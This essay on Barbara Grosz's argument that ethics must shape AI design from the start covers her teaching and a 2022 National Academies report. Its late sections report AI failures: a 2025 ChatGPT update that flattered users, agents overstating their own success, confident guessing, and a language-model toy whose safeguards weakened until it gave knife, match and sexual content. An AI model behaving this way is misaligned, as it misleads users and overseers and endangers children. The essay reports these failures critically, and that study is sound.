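# Barbara Grosz on responsible computing and ethics in AI system design

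## Who Barbara Grosz is and where she has spoken on ethics in design

Barbara Grosz, an American computer scientist at Harvard University, holds that the people who build a computer system must consider its ethical effects from the start of its design. She believes they cannot patch ethics onto a finished system, just as they cannot patch on the ability to cooperate with people.

Grosz works in artificial intelligence (AI), specifically natural-language processing, which deals with human speech and text. In 1993 she became the first woman president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. She led Harvard's Radcliffe Institute for Advanced Study from 2007 to 2011, and in 2017 she received the Lifetime Achievement Award of the Association for Computational Linguistics. She told the writer Martin Ford, for his book *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), that her career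 was "a series of happy accidents" and that she had gone to college expecting to teach seventh-grade mathematics.

### From dialogue to teamwork

SRI International, a research institute in California, hired Grosz in 1973 as a research mathematician, according to Harvard Magazine's *Confronting pitfalls of machine learning, artificial intelligence* (2019). Her colleagues there were building a system to understand speech and gave her the part that would handle context. Grosz recalls in *Smart Enough to Talk With Us?* (2018) that everyone in the speech projects of the time knew context mattered, but nobody had found a way to compute it.

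She began by collecting conversations in which an expert told an apprentice how to assemble equipment. The two sat in separate rooms and typed to each other by teletype, and the apprentice believed that the expert was a computer. (Researchers later named this set-up a "Wizard of Oz" experiment, and to her knowledge hers were the first.) In one task the expert told the apprentice to assemble an air compressor and, half an hour later, typed "Plug it in", although neither had mentioned the compressor in between. Every apprentice understood that "it" meant the compressor, because both people had the completed compressor in mind. A program that looked for the last suitable noun would have picked the wrong object.

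Grosz concluded that the structure of a conversation about a task mirrors the structure of the task. A dialogue system, a computer system that converses with people, therefore has to keep track of what the people are doing and why, as well as what they say.

That requirement drew her into the study of teamwork. She and the computer scientist Candace Sidner tried to represent the purposes behind a conversation by combining the speakers' separate plans, but found that this didn't work. They instead developed SharedPlans, a formal theory of what agents must intend and believe in order to act together, which Grosz then extended with Sarit Kraus. She has since applied the theory to health care, working with Stanford paediatricians on software to help the 12 to 15 people who typically look after a child with a complex condition tell each other what they need to know.

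In both lines of work, she saw that people bring to machines the expectations they have of each other. Grosz argues that someone who hears a system answer one question well will assume it can answer similar ones, because that assumption is safe with a human speaker. People also expect teammates to turn down jobs they can't do, and she and Kraus made this a principle of their theory. A system that fails to meet either expectation may only annoy its user, but it may also leave someone without help in an emergency, in which case the engineering gap becomes an ethical problem.

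### The course of autumn 2015

Grosz taught Harvard's introductory AI course from 1987 to 2001, when the subject was still largely theoretical. By the time she revived it in 2013 and 2014, companies had put AI systems into real use. In a talk reported in Stanford HAI's *Teaching Responsible Computer Science*, she recalled that two products especially pushed her to bring ethics into her teaching, Apple's voice assistant Siri and IBM's Watson, the program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. In autumn 2015 she opened a new course, "Intelligent Systems: Design and Ethical Challenges".

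The course mixed its two subjects week by week. *Embedded EthiCS* (Grosz, Grant and colleagues, 2018) describes a part on machines that make decisions. Students learned how reinforcement learning lets a system find out by trial and error how to collect the most reward, and looked at its use in self-driving cars. In the same part, they read virtue ethics and discussed what a car should do when it cannot avoid a collision. For the first assignment of the course, students tested the assistants on their phones to find where the assistants failed. For a final project, two students built a personal running coach program and had to analyse the privacy of the runner's exercise data and the possible harm to the runner's health.

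By the following year, more than 140 students were applying for 25 places, according to Harvard Magazine. Karoff (2019), in *Embedding ethics in computer science curriculum*, gives 140 for 30 places, while Grosz and colleagues put the class at between 24 and 36 students. By any of these figures, several students applied for each place, and each had to write a substantial application, which is good evidence that Harvard students wanted the course. It doesn't show whether the teaching changed how anyone designs a system, and Grosz and her co-teachers noticed that even committed students lost sight of ethics once they had a technical task to do.

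One small course could not meet the demand. Grosz told Karoff that her colleagues in computer science thought the subject important, but "they didn't have expertise in ethics to teach it themselves". She already had philosophers in her own classroom, including Jeffrey Behrends, who taught the course with her. An introduction to Alison Simmons, a Harvard philosopher who later chaired her department, led the two to found Embedded EthiCS, which puts ethics sessions taught by philosophers into ordinary computer science courses. The programme started with four courses in spring 2017.

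Simmons told Karoff that the programme avoids a separate ethics course because one can suggest to students that ethics is something to think about after the "real" work. Grosz objects to the same ordering in system design, so the programme applies her claim about design to the curriculum.

### Responsible computing and the neutral tool

Responsible computing means examining the ethical and social effects of computing research and development, and acting on them, as part of the work. Both are equally important, so a team that writes down the risks of its product and then releases it unchanged has done only the first part.

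To do the other half, the team needs ethical reasoning, which Grosz and her co-authors treat as a skill that people acquire by practice rather than a list of rules. They want students to be able to spot a moral problem before it does harm, use concepts from moral philosophy to weigh the reasons on each side, both alone and with others, and defend their choice. Grosz told Harvard Magazine that most of these problems have no single right answer. She admits that this is hard on computer scientists, who are used to proving that an answer is correct.

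Both terms rest on the idea of values in design, which is that design choices favour some people's interests and aims over others', whether or not the designer intends it. An older view holds that technology is value-neutral. A knife can cut bread or a throat, and all the praise or blame belongs to the person holding it. In computing, this view makes engineers responsible for building a system that works and leaves the rest to whoever buys, uses or regulates it. The view has some merit, since the same database software can serve a hospital or a secret police, and its programmers cannot foresee every customer. Others had rejected it long before Grosz took up the question, among them Batya Friedman, who from the 1990s developed value sensitive design, a method for taking account of human values throughout the design of a technology.

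Grosz and colleagues reject it too, writing that computing technologies cannot be regarded as "unambiguously beneficial or even value-neutral". They mention facial recognition software that discriminates against people of colour and self-driving cars that cannot cope with jaywalking pedestrians. These examples alone do not settle the matter, because a defender of neutrality can call them malfunctions that better engineering would fix without any talk of values.

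The same paper makes the stronger point that designers often have to choose between competing values, such as efficiency and accessibility for a wide range of users. Engineering skill cannot determine how much of one to give up for the other. Grosz returned to this in 2026 with the example of a ride-hailing app, under the heading "Optimality is Value Laden" in slides titled *AI Impacts on Post-Secondary Tech Education*. If the software learns to maximise the number of trips completed per hour, cars will tend to gather where trips are short and plentiful, and people in outlying districts will wait longer. If the company instead rewards short waiting times everywhere, those people gain and riders in the centre may lose. The software works correctly in both cases, and the difference comes from what someone chose to reward during design.

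### Her statements from 2018 to 2026

Grosz states her claim most plainly in her award paper of April 2018, which she wrote alone and based on her talk as winner of the 2017 lifetime award. Most of the paper is a technical history of dialogue research. In two paragraphs just before the acknowledgments, she argues that "ethics must be taken into account from the start of system design". She asks readers to apply this to their data, the systems they build with it and their claims about what those systems can do.

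*Embedded EthiCS*, published the same year, makes a fuller case, but its arguments belong to all seven of its authors, four of them from Harvard's philosophy department. So does its best-known line, that students should learn to think about what technology they should create as well as what they could create. Grosz has since made the same point in her own name, so it is fair to call it her view, though she may not have been the first to put it that way.

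Two press articles followed in 2019. "Ethics permeates the design of almost every computer system or algorithm", Grosz told Karoff, who also reports her fantasy that whenever a computer scientist sits down to write an algorithm, a message flashes up asking whether they have thought about the ethical implications. In the Harvard Magazine article, the sentence about designing systems "with ethical principles in mind from the start" is the journalist's paraphrase of what Grosz and her colleagues want students to learn, so it is weaker evidence of her own wording than the direct quotations around it.

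The longest text connected with Grosz's name is *Fostering Responsible Computing Research*, a 2022 report by a committee she chaired for the US National Academies, which advise the government on science. The committee's members came from computing, the social sciences, philosophy and law. They were asked to consider what researchers could do about the effects of their work "in all phases of research from proposal to publication", and they made practical recommendations to researchers, funders, universities and publishers. They also wanted researchers to involve stakeholders, meaning everyone a system affects, including people who never use it. The committee agreed on these positions together, so they aren't evidence of what Grosz alone would have written. She has kept the two apart herself in a talk on the report, whose abstract, in the University of Toronto's *Fostering responsible computing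 research*, lists the committee's findings first and "some personal reflections" afterwards.

On 7 March 2023 she gave the keynote, scheduled for fifteen minutes, at Stanford HAI's *Embedded Ethics Conference* (2023) on teaching responsible computing. Stanford HAI also lists a recording of the event. Her slides, *Embedded EthiCS: Origins, Evolutions & Lessons*, are mostly a history of the Harvard programme. They trace its roots to a Stanford research project on language that predates the 2015 course, and name David Israel of SRI and the philosopher John Perry. They mention ChatGPT, then about three months old, in a single line saying that it and "its siblings" had arrived.

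She said more about such systems in a short signed piece on generative AI. It appears in the NAS/NAE/NAM Working Group's *Perspectives on AI from Across the Disciplines*, a chapter of *Realizing the Promise and Minimizing the Perils of AI for Science*, which Jamieson, Kearney and Mazza edited and published in November 2024. The piece grew out of two retreats, which Jamieson and colleagues date to November 2023 and February 2024, and the editors condensed what participants submitted. Grosz calls the successes of generative AI in her field "stunning" and argues that its power makes it even more important for researchers, developers and those who deploy systems to ask which systems they should build. The same book contains a statement on scientific integrity that she wrote with 23 others.

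Her most recent appearance on the subject was at a National Academies workshop on 30 March 2026. The agenda, National Academies' *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Education and Workforce Trajectories in Tech* (2026), lists her as professor emerita, on a panel with speakers from Miami Dade College and Amazon Web Services. Apart from pointing to teaching materials, Grosz filled her slides with questions for use in class, such as which measure of fairness a designer should favour when measures conflict, and why anyone should learn the skills a computer science degree teaches if generative AI can do much of the same work. She left the questions open, which fits her aim of teaching reasoning.

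In *Navigating the Turbulent Future of AI and Work*, Frueh (2026) reports that Grosz told the workshop, "Every postsecondary computing educational program can teach ethics". As an example, Grosz said students might ask whether an AI system's reward structure should benefit the least well-off, benefit society as a whole, or maximise profit. She spoke about teaching, and neither her slides nor Frueh's account includes her judgement of any particular AI system of 2026.

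## Why she says ethics must come at the start of design

Grosz spends only two paragraphs on this claim in her 2018 paper, so most of the support for it comes from her teaching, the 2022 report and her later slides. The reasons vary in strength, and some support a slightly different conclusion from hers.

### The comparison with teamwork

In the 2018 paper, Grosz supports her claim by comparing ethics with collaboration, which designers cannot patch on either. The part about collaboration rests on SharedPlans, which sets five conditions for a group to act together:

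1. Each member commits to the group's carrying out the whole activity.
2. The members agree on a rough method, which they may leave incomplete and revise as they go.
3. They agree on who does which part, taking into account what each can do.
4. Each member commits to doing the part assigned.
5. Each member commits to the success of the others.

Each condition guards against a particular failure. Without the first commitment, a member may quit halfway through, or run into trouble and tell nobody. If the last is missing, members may do their own parts perfectly while a colleague fails because nobody helps.

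An engineer would struggle to add these commitments later. Suppose a hospital owns two delivery robots, each designed to work alone. One brings medicines from the pharmacy to a handover point, and the other takes them to the wards. When the first robot breaks down, the second waits indefinitely because its plan contains nothing about the first. An engineer can add a rule that a robot must report a breakdown. Then the first robot occupies the only lift when the second needs it, and the engineer adds a rule about lifts. Each rule covers one failure that somebody has already seen. A robot whose planning software treated the other's success as one of its own goals could derive both rules, and others that nobody has thought of, but the engineer would have to rebuild the software to make this possible.

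Grosz had made the claim about collaboration in her 1994 presidential address to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. In *A Reading of Barbara J. Grosz's Collaborative Systems*, a short note for a university course, Hoffman (2003) judged that she had not clearly supported it. He also doubted that commitment is the right thing to ask about in a machine, since machines are subordinate to people and so follow their goals by definition. But a machine can obey without helping, as the robot at the handover point does when it follows its instructions exactly. Hoffman's complaint about support is stronger, because showing that teamwork needs special commitments does not by itself show that nobody can add them later.

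Today's chatbots are also some evidence against the claim. Their developers first train a language model to continue text, then train it to answer questions and follow a person's purpose, so much of the cooperative behaviour is added late. A defender could reply that this later training is part of the design because it changes the model itself and happens before release.

Grosz may be right about teamwork, but she extends the claim to ethics in one sentence, without arguing that ethics is hard to add later for the same reason. Sometimes it is. When an assistant gives useless answers to a person in an emergency, the ethical failure is a failure of teamwork, so it is just as hard to fix.

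Other faults can be patched, at least partly. In 2018 a Google researcher typed a sentence about meeting an investor, and Gmail suggested completing the message with "Do you want to meet him?" According to the committee behind the 2022 report, Google could not reliably remove the bias, so it removed such suggestions. This stopped the offence but did not fix its cause. That is a fair reason to consider ethics early in design, but it doesn't show that late repair is impossible.

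### What designers forget

Grosz found better evidence in the course she began teaching in 2015. Her 2023 slides include the wording of an exercise in which students imagined working on the "money team" at a social media company. The team was responsible for advertising revenue and had just signed a major client with a new fitness product.

The students had to compare two kinds of recommendation algorithm. A user-user algorithm finds people who resemble a given user and recommends what those people liked, while an item-item algorithm recommends things similar to those the user already liked. They then had to list five features of a user's profile or data that the company might use to decide who would see the advertisement, and where. The instructions don't mention ethics, but the product makes the ethical problem fairly easy to find, because the data that best predict interest in a fitness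 product might include a person's weight, or posts about hating their body.

Grosz described the exercise in the Harvard Gazette's *Trailblazing initiative marries ethics, tech* (2020). The client in this account is a clothing manufacturer, so she probably used more than one version. The class had just discussed an experiment in which Facebook secretly altered people's news feeds to see how their emotions changed, and the students were outraged. Two days later, when they were designing a recommender system, Grosz asked what information they would need from customers. No group discussed the ethics of collecting it. When she taught the course again, only one student had thought about ethics, and had decided that "it didn't seem relevant".

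Grosz and colleagues repeatedly saw committed students lose sight of ethics in this way, both in this course and in another on privacy and technology.

These accounts are teachers' recollections, with no count of the groups and no comparison class. The students may have just answered the question they were given, since a teacher who asks for five useful features will tend to get them. That explanation still fits Grosz's argument well, because an engineer at a company also works from a brief that somebody else wrote, and the brief may mention only revenue. The lone student is a harder case because she had considered ethics and ruled it out. She needed to see why the data raised a moral question, and a reminder to think about ethics would not have shown her that.

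The story also suggests that discussing ethics before the work starts may not be enough. These students had talked about ethics only two days before they began, and it made no difference. A company that holds an ethics meeting when it launches a project, then leaves its engineers to it, could expect the same result. The exercise suggests that designers should consider ethics during the work, when they decide what information to collect. Grosz draws the same conclusion. She told the Harvard Gazette that designers should think about information while deciding what to gather, and "not collect everything and then say 'Oh, I shouldn't have this information'".

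### The price of a late repair

The committee that Grosz chaired gave a more practical reason. Stanford HAI's *Computer Scientists Can't Treat Social and Ethical Impacts as an Afterthought* (2022) quotes its warning that it is "much easier to design a technology correctly from the start" than to fix it later. The committee explained that researchers who look for harms late have less time to find them and have already put money and thought into an approach they may have to scrap. Like Grosz in 2018, the committee drew a comparison with a field where the point was already familiar. In computer security, the usual advice is to consider protection from the start because adding it afterwards works badly.

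Their example was the browser cookie, a small piece of data that a website asks a browser to store and send back on later visits. The designers of cookies wanted them for uses such as letting an online shop remember what is in a customer's basket. But a web page can contain an advertisement or an invisible image from another company's server, and that server can set a cookie too. Whenever the same browser loads another page with material from that company, it sends the cookie back, and the company can compile a list of pages the person has visited.

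John Hennessy, a computer scientist who sat on the committee and was then chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, told Stanford HAI that researchers could have prevented some of this. If they had considered privacy at the outset, they could have built in more protection before cookies became a universal standard.

Evidence from the time supports his point that repair is difficult. A 2001 lecture at the University of Washington described the industry's sustained effort since 1995 to obtain users' informed consent to cookies. Some remedies had already become difficult or impossible because they required changes beyond the browser. Most web pages still contain at least one tracker.

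Cookies are a favourable example for her argument because everyone now knows what went wrong. A designer in the mid-1990s would have had to pick out tracking from many imaginable problems, each of which takes time to examine. Suppose that examining one possible harm during design takes a day, and repairing a real one after release takes fifty. If one in ten of the harms that designers imagine turns out to be real, ten days of examination save fifty days of repair. If only one in a hundred does, they spend a hundred days to save the same fifty, and would have done better to wait. But this calculation includes only the developer's time. The harm people suffer before the repair may be the best reason not to wait.

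Late repair can also be easy. A company that runs software on its own servers can often change it overnight for every user, whereas cookies were hard to change because so much of the web depended on them. The argument that late repair is difficult is therefore strongest for standards, published data sets and other things people build on. Researchers produce many of these, so the argument fits a report about research better than it fits commercial products in general.

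### Ten cars and two districts

Some design choices set one group's interests against another's, so better foresight would not help with every problem. The designer of the ride-hailing app that Grosz used as an example in 2026 faces such a choice in picking a reward function, the formula for the score that the system tries to maximize. She gives no figures, so those that follow are invented.

An app has ten cars. A car in the city centre completes 4 trips an hour, and a car at the edge of the city, where distances are longer, completes 2. Every hour, people request 40 trips in the centre and 8 at the edge. If *k* cars work at the edge, and *k* is no more than 4, the app completes 4(10 − *k*) + 2*k* = 40 − 2*k* trips an hour. Each car that moves to the edge therefore reduces the total by two trips an hour.

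| What the designer asks for | Cars at the edge | Trips in the centre | Trips at the edge | Total trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As many trips as possible | 0 | 40 of 40 | 0 of 8 | 40 |
| At least half of edge requests served | 2 | 32 of 40 | 4 of 8 | 36 |
| Every edge request served | 4 | 24 of 40 | 8 of 8 | 32 |

A system that maximises trips sends nobody to the edge, and it is working as designed. If the designer requires it to serve half the requests there, four people at the edge get a ride and eight in the centre lose one, so the total falls by four trips. The designer cannot determine whether that is worthwhile by measuring the software.

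Instead of setting a fixed rule, the designer might give the system extra reward for edge trips. If an edge trip earns *w* times as much as a centre trip, a car earns 4 points an hour in the centre and 2*w* at the edge. The system then sends no cars to the edge if *w* is below 2, and four if *w* is above 2. The compromise of two cars is never the single best answer unless someone writes it in. Someone also has to choose *w*, even if they choose to leave it at 1.

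The committee made the same point with a restaurant menu. The owner has to list the dishes in some order, and a dish's position affects how many people choose it, so the owner can favour healthy dishes or profitable ones. The committee also found this kind of conflict in real software, such as shift-scheduling programs, where managers may want efficiency and workers may want predictable hours.

This is a good argument against the idea of the neutral tool, but it doesn't yet show that the choice has to come early, because the company could launch with one reward function and replace it a month later. A better reason for deciding early is that the system can stop recording demand from the people it fails to serve. If people at the edge learn that no car ever comes, they stop opening the app, and the company then records hardly any demand there. An engineer who reviews the service a year later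 will find it efficient, with few unmet requests. To notice the problem, the company would have needed to decide at the start that people without a ride were worth counting.

This also doesn't mean that the designer should be the one to decide. Sarah Brayne of the University of Texas told the committee that people must decide what they want before turning to the technology. In criminal justice, for instance, they might want less crime, fewer prisoners or better use of scarce police. A city council may have a stronger claim than an engineer to decide how many rides people at the edge of the city get.

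### The case for waiting

Most of these reasons assume that designers can tell early on what a system will do to people. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, doubted this in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that while a technology is new, people can change it easily but cannot yet see why they should. By the time they see the harm, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. The history of cookies fits this dilemma. Grosz's committee argued from the expense of late changes, but if Collingridge is right that harms are hard to foresee, early reviewers will often look for the wrong ones.

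The problem is worse for general-purpose systems, as Hennessy acknowledged even while promoting the report. He told Stanford HAI that people can use foundation models, large models that others adapt to many tasks, for "all kinds of things that the developers never intended". A vaccine may have side effects, he said, but doctors give it for one narrow purpose. Eden Medina of MIT told the committee that people with good intentions often don't understand the full implications of their work, and asked "how could they possibly". Caution can also hurt people, because a team that restricts a system over an imagined harm may deny it to those who would have benefited, and they will probably never find out.

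Some developers conclude that they should release a system in steps and learn from how people use it, which OpenAI calls iterative deployment. In *How We Think About Safety and Alignment* (2025), OpenAI argued that AI will advance through a series of increasingly useful systems, and that developers can make the next one safe by learning from the current one. This is a serious answer to Collingridge, because a developer who keeps control of a system can keep it easy to change while finding out what needs to change.

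In April 2025, OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, then withdrew the update within days after users complained that it flattered them and praised bad ideas. The episode shows both the attraction and the weakness of considering ethics at the start of design. A committee at the start of the project probably would not have predicted that particular fault. But some of OpenAI's own testers had felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off, and the company released it anyway.

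Learning from release also makes the public part of the experiment. In a 2023 talk reported by Stanford HAI, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, another member of Grosz's committee, said of generative AI that "we're all part of an A/B testing cycle". In an A/B test, a company gives different versions of a product to different people and compares the results. The method works best for harms that appear quickly and that users can report, so it can miss harm to people at the edge of the city who have given up on the ride-hailing app and don't complain.

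### Asking again at every stage

The committee accepted that researchers will always have limited knowledge of the situations in which their systems operate. For projects with social aims, it therefore recommended involving stakeholders "from the start of design through deployment, testing, and redesign", along with social scientists and experts in the field where people will use the system.

The clearest example comes from hospitals, where developers designed electronic medical records without involving clinical staff, and the results were poor. By contrast, the team behind Sepsis Watch, which warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, studied how nurses already dealt with the condition and designed the system around their work. In the 1990s, engineers designing a cleaning robot for the health-care company Kaiser Permanente also consulted the hospital's cleaners, who knew practical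 ways of fighting infection that the clinical staff could not have told them about.

The committee gathered these success stories largely from invited speakers, and they don't include similar projects that did well without consultation. But they do show a gap in the case for waiting. Collingridge was concerned with what nobody can know early on, whereas the nurses and cleaners already knew what the engineers needed to hear. If developers wait until release to learn such things, patients bear the consequences of problems that an earlier conversation could have revealed.

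For effects that can't be foreseen, the committee wanted researchers to publish the known limits of what they make and keep that information current. It also told them to write down their design assumptions and, where possible, build in safeguards that prompt a review when those assumptions fail. For example, the ride-hailing company could record that it expects 8 requests an hour at the edge and have the software alert someone if the number falls to 4.

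The committee also allowed for gradual release. Its options for potentially harmful software included limiting access, monitoring use and releasing a weakened version. Its members and the advocates of iterative deployment therefore agree about much of what should happen after release. They differ in emphasis because the committee also wanted to hear, before release, from people who would never be users.

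That advice is easier to follow for a hospital system than for a general-purpose model. The designers of Sepsis Watch could find the nurses, but when hundreds of millions of people may use a model, nearly everyone is a stakeholder. The committee gave no method for choosing among them. Consultation can also reveal a conflict without settling it, since riders in the centre and riders at the edge may still want the same cars after each group has explained its interests.

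Publishing a system's limits has a similar weakness, because no one has to follow a warning. Hennessy offered it only as "a caveat that people can use as guidelines", and someone who intends to misuse a system may find a list of its faults helpful. The committee left scientific societies to work out when researchers should withhold something altogether. That decision matters most when a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, since a later redesign will not change the copies people already have.

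## Her warnings about chatbots, and how they stand in 2026

Grosz has asked that a system turn down a task it cannot do. This is a stronger requirement than publishing a list of the system's limits, which only helps people who read it. She took the rule from her theory of teamwork and used it in 2018 to criticise the voice assistants and chatbots of the time. Her examples are now dated, but researchers have since tested language models on much the same points.

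### The ability rule

SharedPlans represents each team member's commitment to an assigned part as an intention. Grosz adds a point from the philosophy of action, that an agent can't intend something it is unable to do. A person may wish to run a mile in three minutes, but nobody who knows how far that is beyond the world record can intend to do it this afternoon. Her rule follows in three steps:

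1. To commit to a task is to intend to do it.
2. An agent can intend only what it is able to do.
3. An agent that knows it cannot do a task therefore cannot commit to it.

If the agent accepts the task anyway, its teammates rely on a commitment that doesn't exist. Grosz wrote in 2018 that every dialogue system should obey this rule and that few did.

The second step is too strong if taken literally. A builder can sincerely intend to finish a roof by Friday and then find that the beams are rotten. The formal version of SharedPlans requires only that the agent *believe* it can do the task. This is easier to defend but much easier to satisfy. A system that always overrates itself never knowingly accepts an impossible task, so it never breaks the rule, however often it fails. The rule protects people only when the system judges its own abilities accurately.

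### The assistants of 2018

One of the failures Grosz described was merely annoying. Someone asked a phone assistant for the nearest gas station and got a list of 16. When the person asked which ones were open, the assistant offered to search the web for the words "Which ones are open?"

Her students found a worse mistake in one assistant. It could locate the nearest emergency room, but when they asked where to get a sprained ankle treated, it gave them web pages on how to treat one. Grosz pointed out that the same mistake could be disastrous if the question were about a heart attack.

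People trusted such systems because they judged them as they would judge a person. As Grosz told Ford, no person you would consider intelligent could answer one of these questions and not the other. A stranger in town may be unable to answer either, but anyone who can direct you to an emergency room knows what it is for. A good answer from a 2018 assistant was very little evidence of what else it could do, and users couldn't see this from the answer.

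Grosz told Ford that systems trained on data could not reason about a speaker's purpose. Someone who tells a computer that the printer is broken, for example, wants it fixed. In a companion to its 2019 article, Harvard Magazine reported that she thought systems able to take part in everyday dialogue were "probably decades hence", though the wording is the journalist's.

Progress was much faster than that. Language models now hold long conversations and usually work out what people want from them. But her warnings don't depend on the forecast, because a system can talk fluently and still give wrong information about what it can do. Fluency may make the problem worse, since users who get many good answers have more reason to trust the next one.

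Grosz has said very little publicly about current language models. In her 2023 slides, her short 2024 piece on generative AI and her 2026 slides, she doesn't assess whether today's chatbots recognise their limits or give safe medical advice. Recent evidence can therefore test what she said about older systems, but it can't confirm her view of ChatGPT, because she hasn't given one.

### Why language models guess

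Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that developers have partly trained language models to break the ability rule. To "hallucinate" is to state a falsehood with confidence. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 5% chance of being right therefore scores higher on average by guessing, like a student in a multiple-choice exam.

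Their remedy is to tell the model how confident it needs to be and to deduct points for errors accordingly. If the required confidence is *t*, a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model whose chance of being right is *p* can then expect a score of

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. Suppose *t* is 75%, so that an error costs three points. A model with a 60% chance of being right can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, and does better to decline. This is close to Grosz's rule with a number attached, and the number can rise with the stakes.

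OpenAI, where three of the four authors worked, published an example alongside the paper. On a test of short factual questions, its older model o4-mini declined to answer 1% of the time, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of the time, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. The older model scores slightly higher by the usual scoring, but if each error subtracted one point, it would score −51 out of 100 and the newer one −4. Developers can evidently get a model to decline far more often while losing few correct answers.

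Declining a job is harder than declining a factual question, because the model has to predict how its own work will turn out. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), Barkan, Black and Sourbut offered models a series of nine programming contracts. A model could refuse a contract, but if it accepted, it earned a dollar for success and lost a dollar for failure. They chose the contracts so that the model had an even chance of being able to complete each one. Accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, while perfect judgement would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

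Every model overestimated its chances of completing the contracts, even when given a record of its earlier failures. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the contracts, and its profits rose. The gain came from general caution, since it got no better at telling which contracts it could complete. GPT-4.1 remained about as confident as before and made roughly zero profit.

Yet the models accepted and refused work much as a rational agent would, given their estimates of their chances of success. Their decisions more or less followed the rule as Grosz wrote it, but the models failed at the work because those estimates were wrong.

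AI agents can also be overconfident about work they have already finished. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), researchers asked agents that had completed a task how likely they were to have succeeded. Agents running on Google's Gemini estimated a 77% chance of success, but only 22% had succeeded. Prompting agents to be more critical of their work reduced this overconfidence but did not eliminate it.

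Developers have since replaced most of these models, and Barkan and colleagues switched off step-by-step reasoning for the contracts, so the exact figures don't describe the leading systems of late 2026. But in their tests, newer and larger models were generally no better at predicting which tasks they could do, although successive Claude models did improve. General progress therefore won't necessarily solve the problem. The documentation that the 2022 report recommends won't solve it either, because users can't tell from a published error rate whether a particular answer is a guess.

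### Medical help

The closest modern test of the emergency-room example is a randomised trial by Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025), *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*. They gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios, such as a young man with a sudden, terrible headache, and asked them to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, often a search engine.

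Given the scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3% on average. People who used the same models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group at identifying the right course of action, and worse at identifying a relevant condition.

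The sprained-ankle assistant failed because it couldn't connect an injury with a place that treats injuries. These models could make that connection, but much of what they knew didn't reach users. Users left out symptoms that mattered, and the models didn't always ask about them. Sometimes a model listed the right condition among several and the user chose another. In one case, two people described symptoms of a brain bleed in similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

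This is good evidence for Grosz's view that a dialogue system must keep track of what a person is trying to do and what they still need to know. It also shows that testing a model on its own can badly overstate how much it will help people.

The participants were acting out a scenario, and someone in real pain might describe it more fully. The models also date from 2024, and later ones may be better at asking questions. To show that this has solved the problem, researchers would need to repeat the trial with ordinary users, because a higher score on a medical exam would not be enough.

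### A person helped by a computer

Grosz complained in 2018 that bad customer-service systems waste people's time and effort. She told Ford she thought companies had first replaced staff who understood problems with cheaper staff who could only follow a script, and then found that a computer could follow the script too.

In her alternative, described in Harvard Magazine, the customer talks to a person, who builds a relationship with them and notices what the computer has misinterpreted. The computer helps that person find the answer faster. This applies the ability rule to the whole team, since the person handles what the software can't.

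Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied something very similar in *Generative AI at Work*. A software company gave its support staff a language model that suggested replies, which they could use, change or ignore. Across 5,172 workers, problems solved per hour rose by 15% on average. Less experienced and less skilled workers gained most, while the best workers got slightly faster but the quality of their work fell a little. Customers also treated the staff more politely.

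These results show that her design can work well, but they compare people who have a computer's help with people who don't. A company considering a chatbot wants to know how either group compares with the chatbot alone, which costs far less. For simple requests, such as resetting a password, a customer may prefer an instant answer from a machine to waiting for a person. Grosz's design makes most sense where requests vary and mistakes have serious consequences.

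Having a person in charge also creates a problem, because a busy worker may approve bad suggestions without reading them. In *Designing AI to Complement Humanity*, Grosz discussed a related difficulty with cars that share the driving, whose designers have to allow for people's mental capacities when the car hands back control.

### Dolls and companions

One of the 2023 slides, headed "An Unmet Challenge," reproduces a conversation between a talking doll and a child. The doll asks the child to name something nice her sister does. The child says her sister does nothing nice, then says she helped with a project and destroyed it. The doll replies, "Oh, yeah, tell me more!" Later it asks whether the child has told her sister lately how cool she is. When the child objects that her sister isn't cool, the doll suggests that her sister might appreciate hearing it. The line about ChatGPT and its siblings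 appears directly below the conversation, without explanation.

The slide credits the New York Times Magazine of September 2015. That month, *Barbie Wants to Get to Know Your Child* (Vlahos, 2015) described how Mattel's Hello Barbie worked. Writers scripted some 8,000 lines and listed the words a child might use in reply to each question. Software picked out those words and chose the next line. If it recognised none, it gave a cheerful reply that would fit almost anything, such as "Really? No way!" A method like this will sometimes answer a complaint with enthusiasm.

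A modern language model would almost certainly notice that the child was upset and avoid the gaffe. But children are more likely to confide in a toy that appears to understand them, which makes another of Grosz's questions more pressing. In a lecture reported by the University of Georgia, she asked whether it was ethical to encourage a child to confide in a computer system and trust its advice.

Telling children the truth about the toy may not help much. Vlahos describes a 2001 experiment in which researchers introduced children to two expressive robots at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Most of the children came to believe that the robots could feel and make friends, and they kept believing it after the researchers showed them how the machines worked. This is awkward for Grosz, who often asks developers to be honest about what their systems can do.

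Newer toys also pose a danger that Hello Barbie avoided. The doll often misinterpreted what children said, but it could only speak lines that an adult had written. For *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested toys that run on language models. One of them, a teddy bear called Kumma, interpreted the testers' questions correctly but told them where to find knives and how to light matches, and discussed sex in detail. Its safeguards weakened as conversations grew longer.

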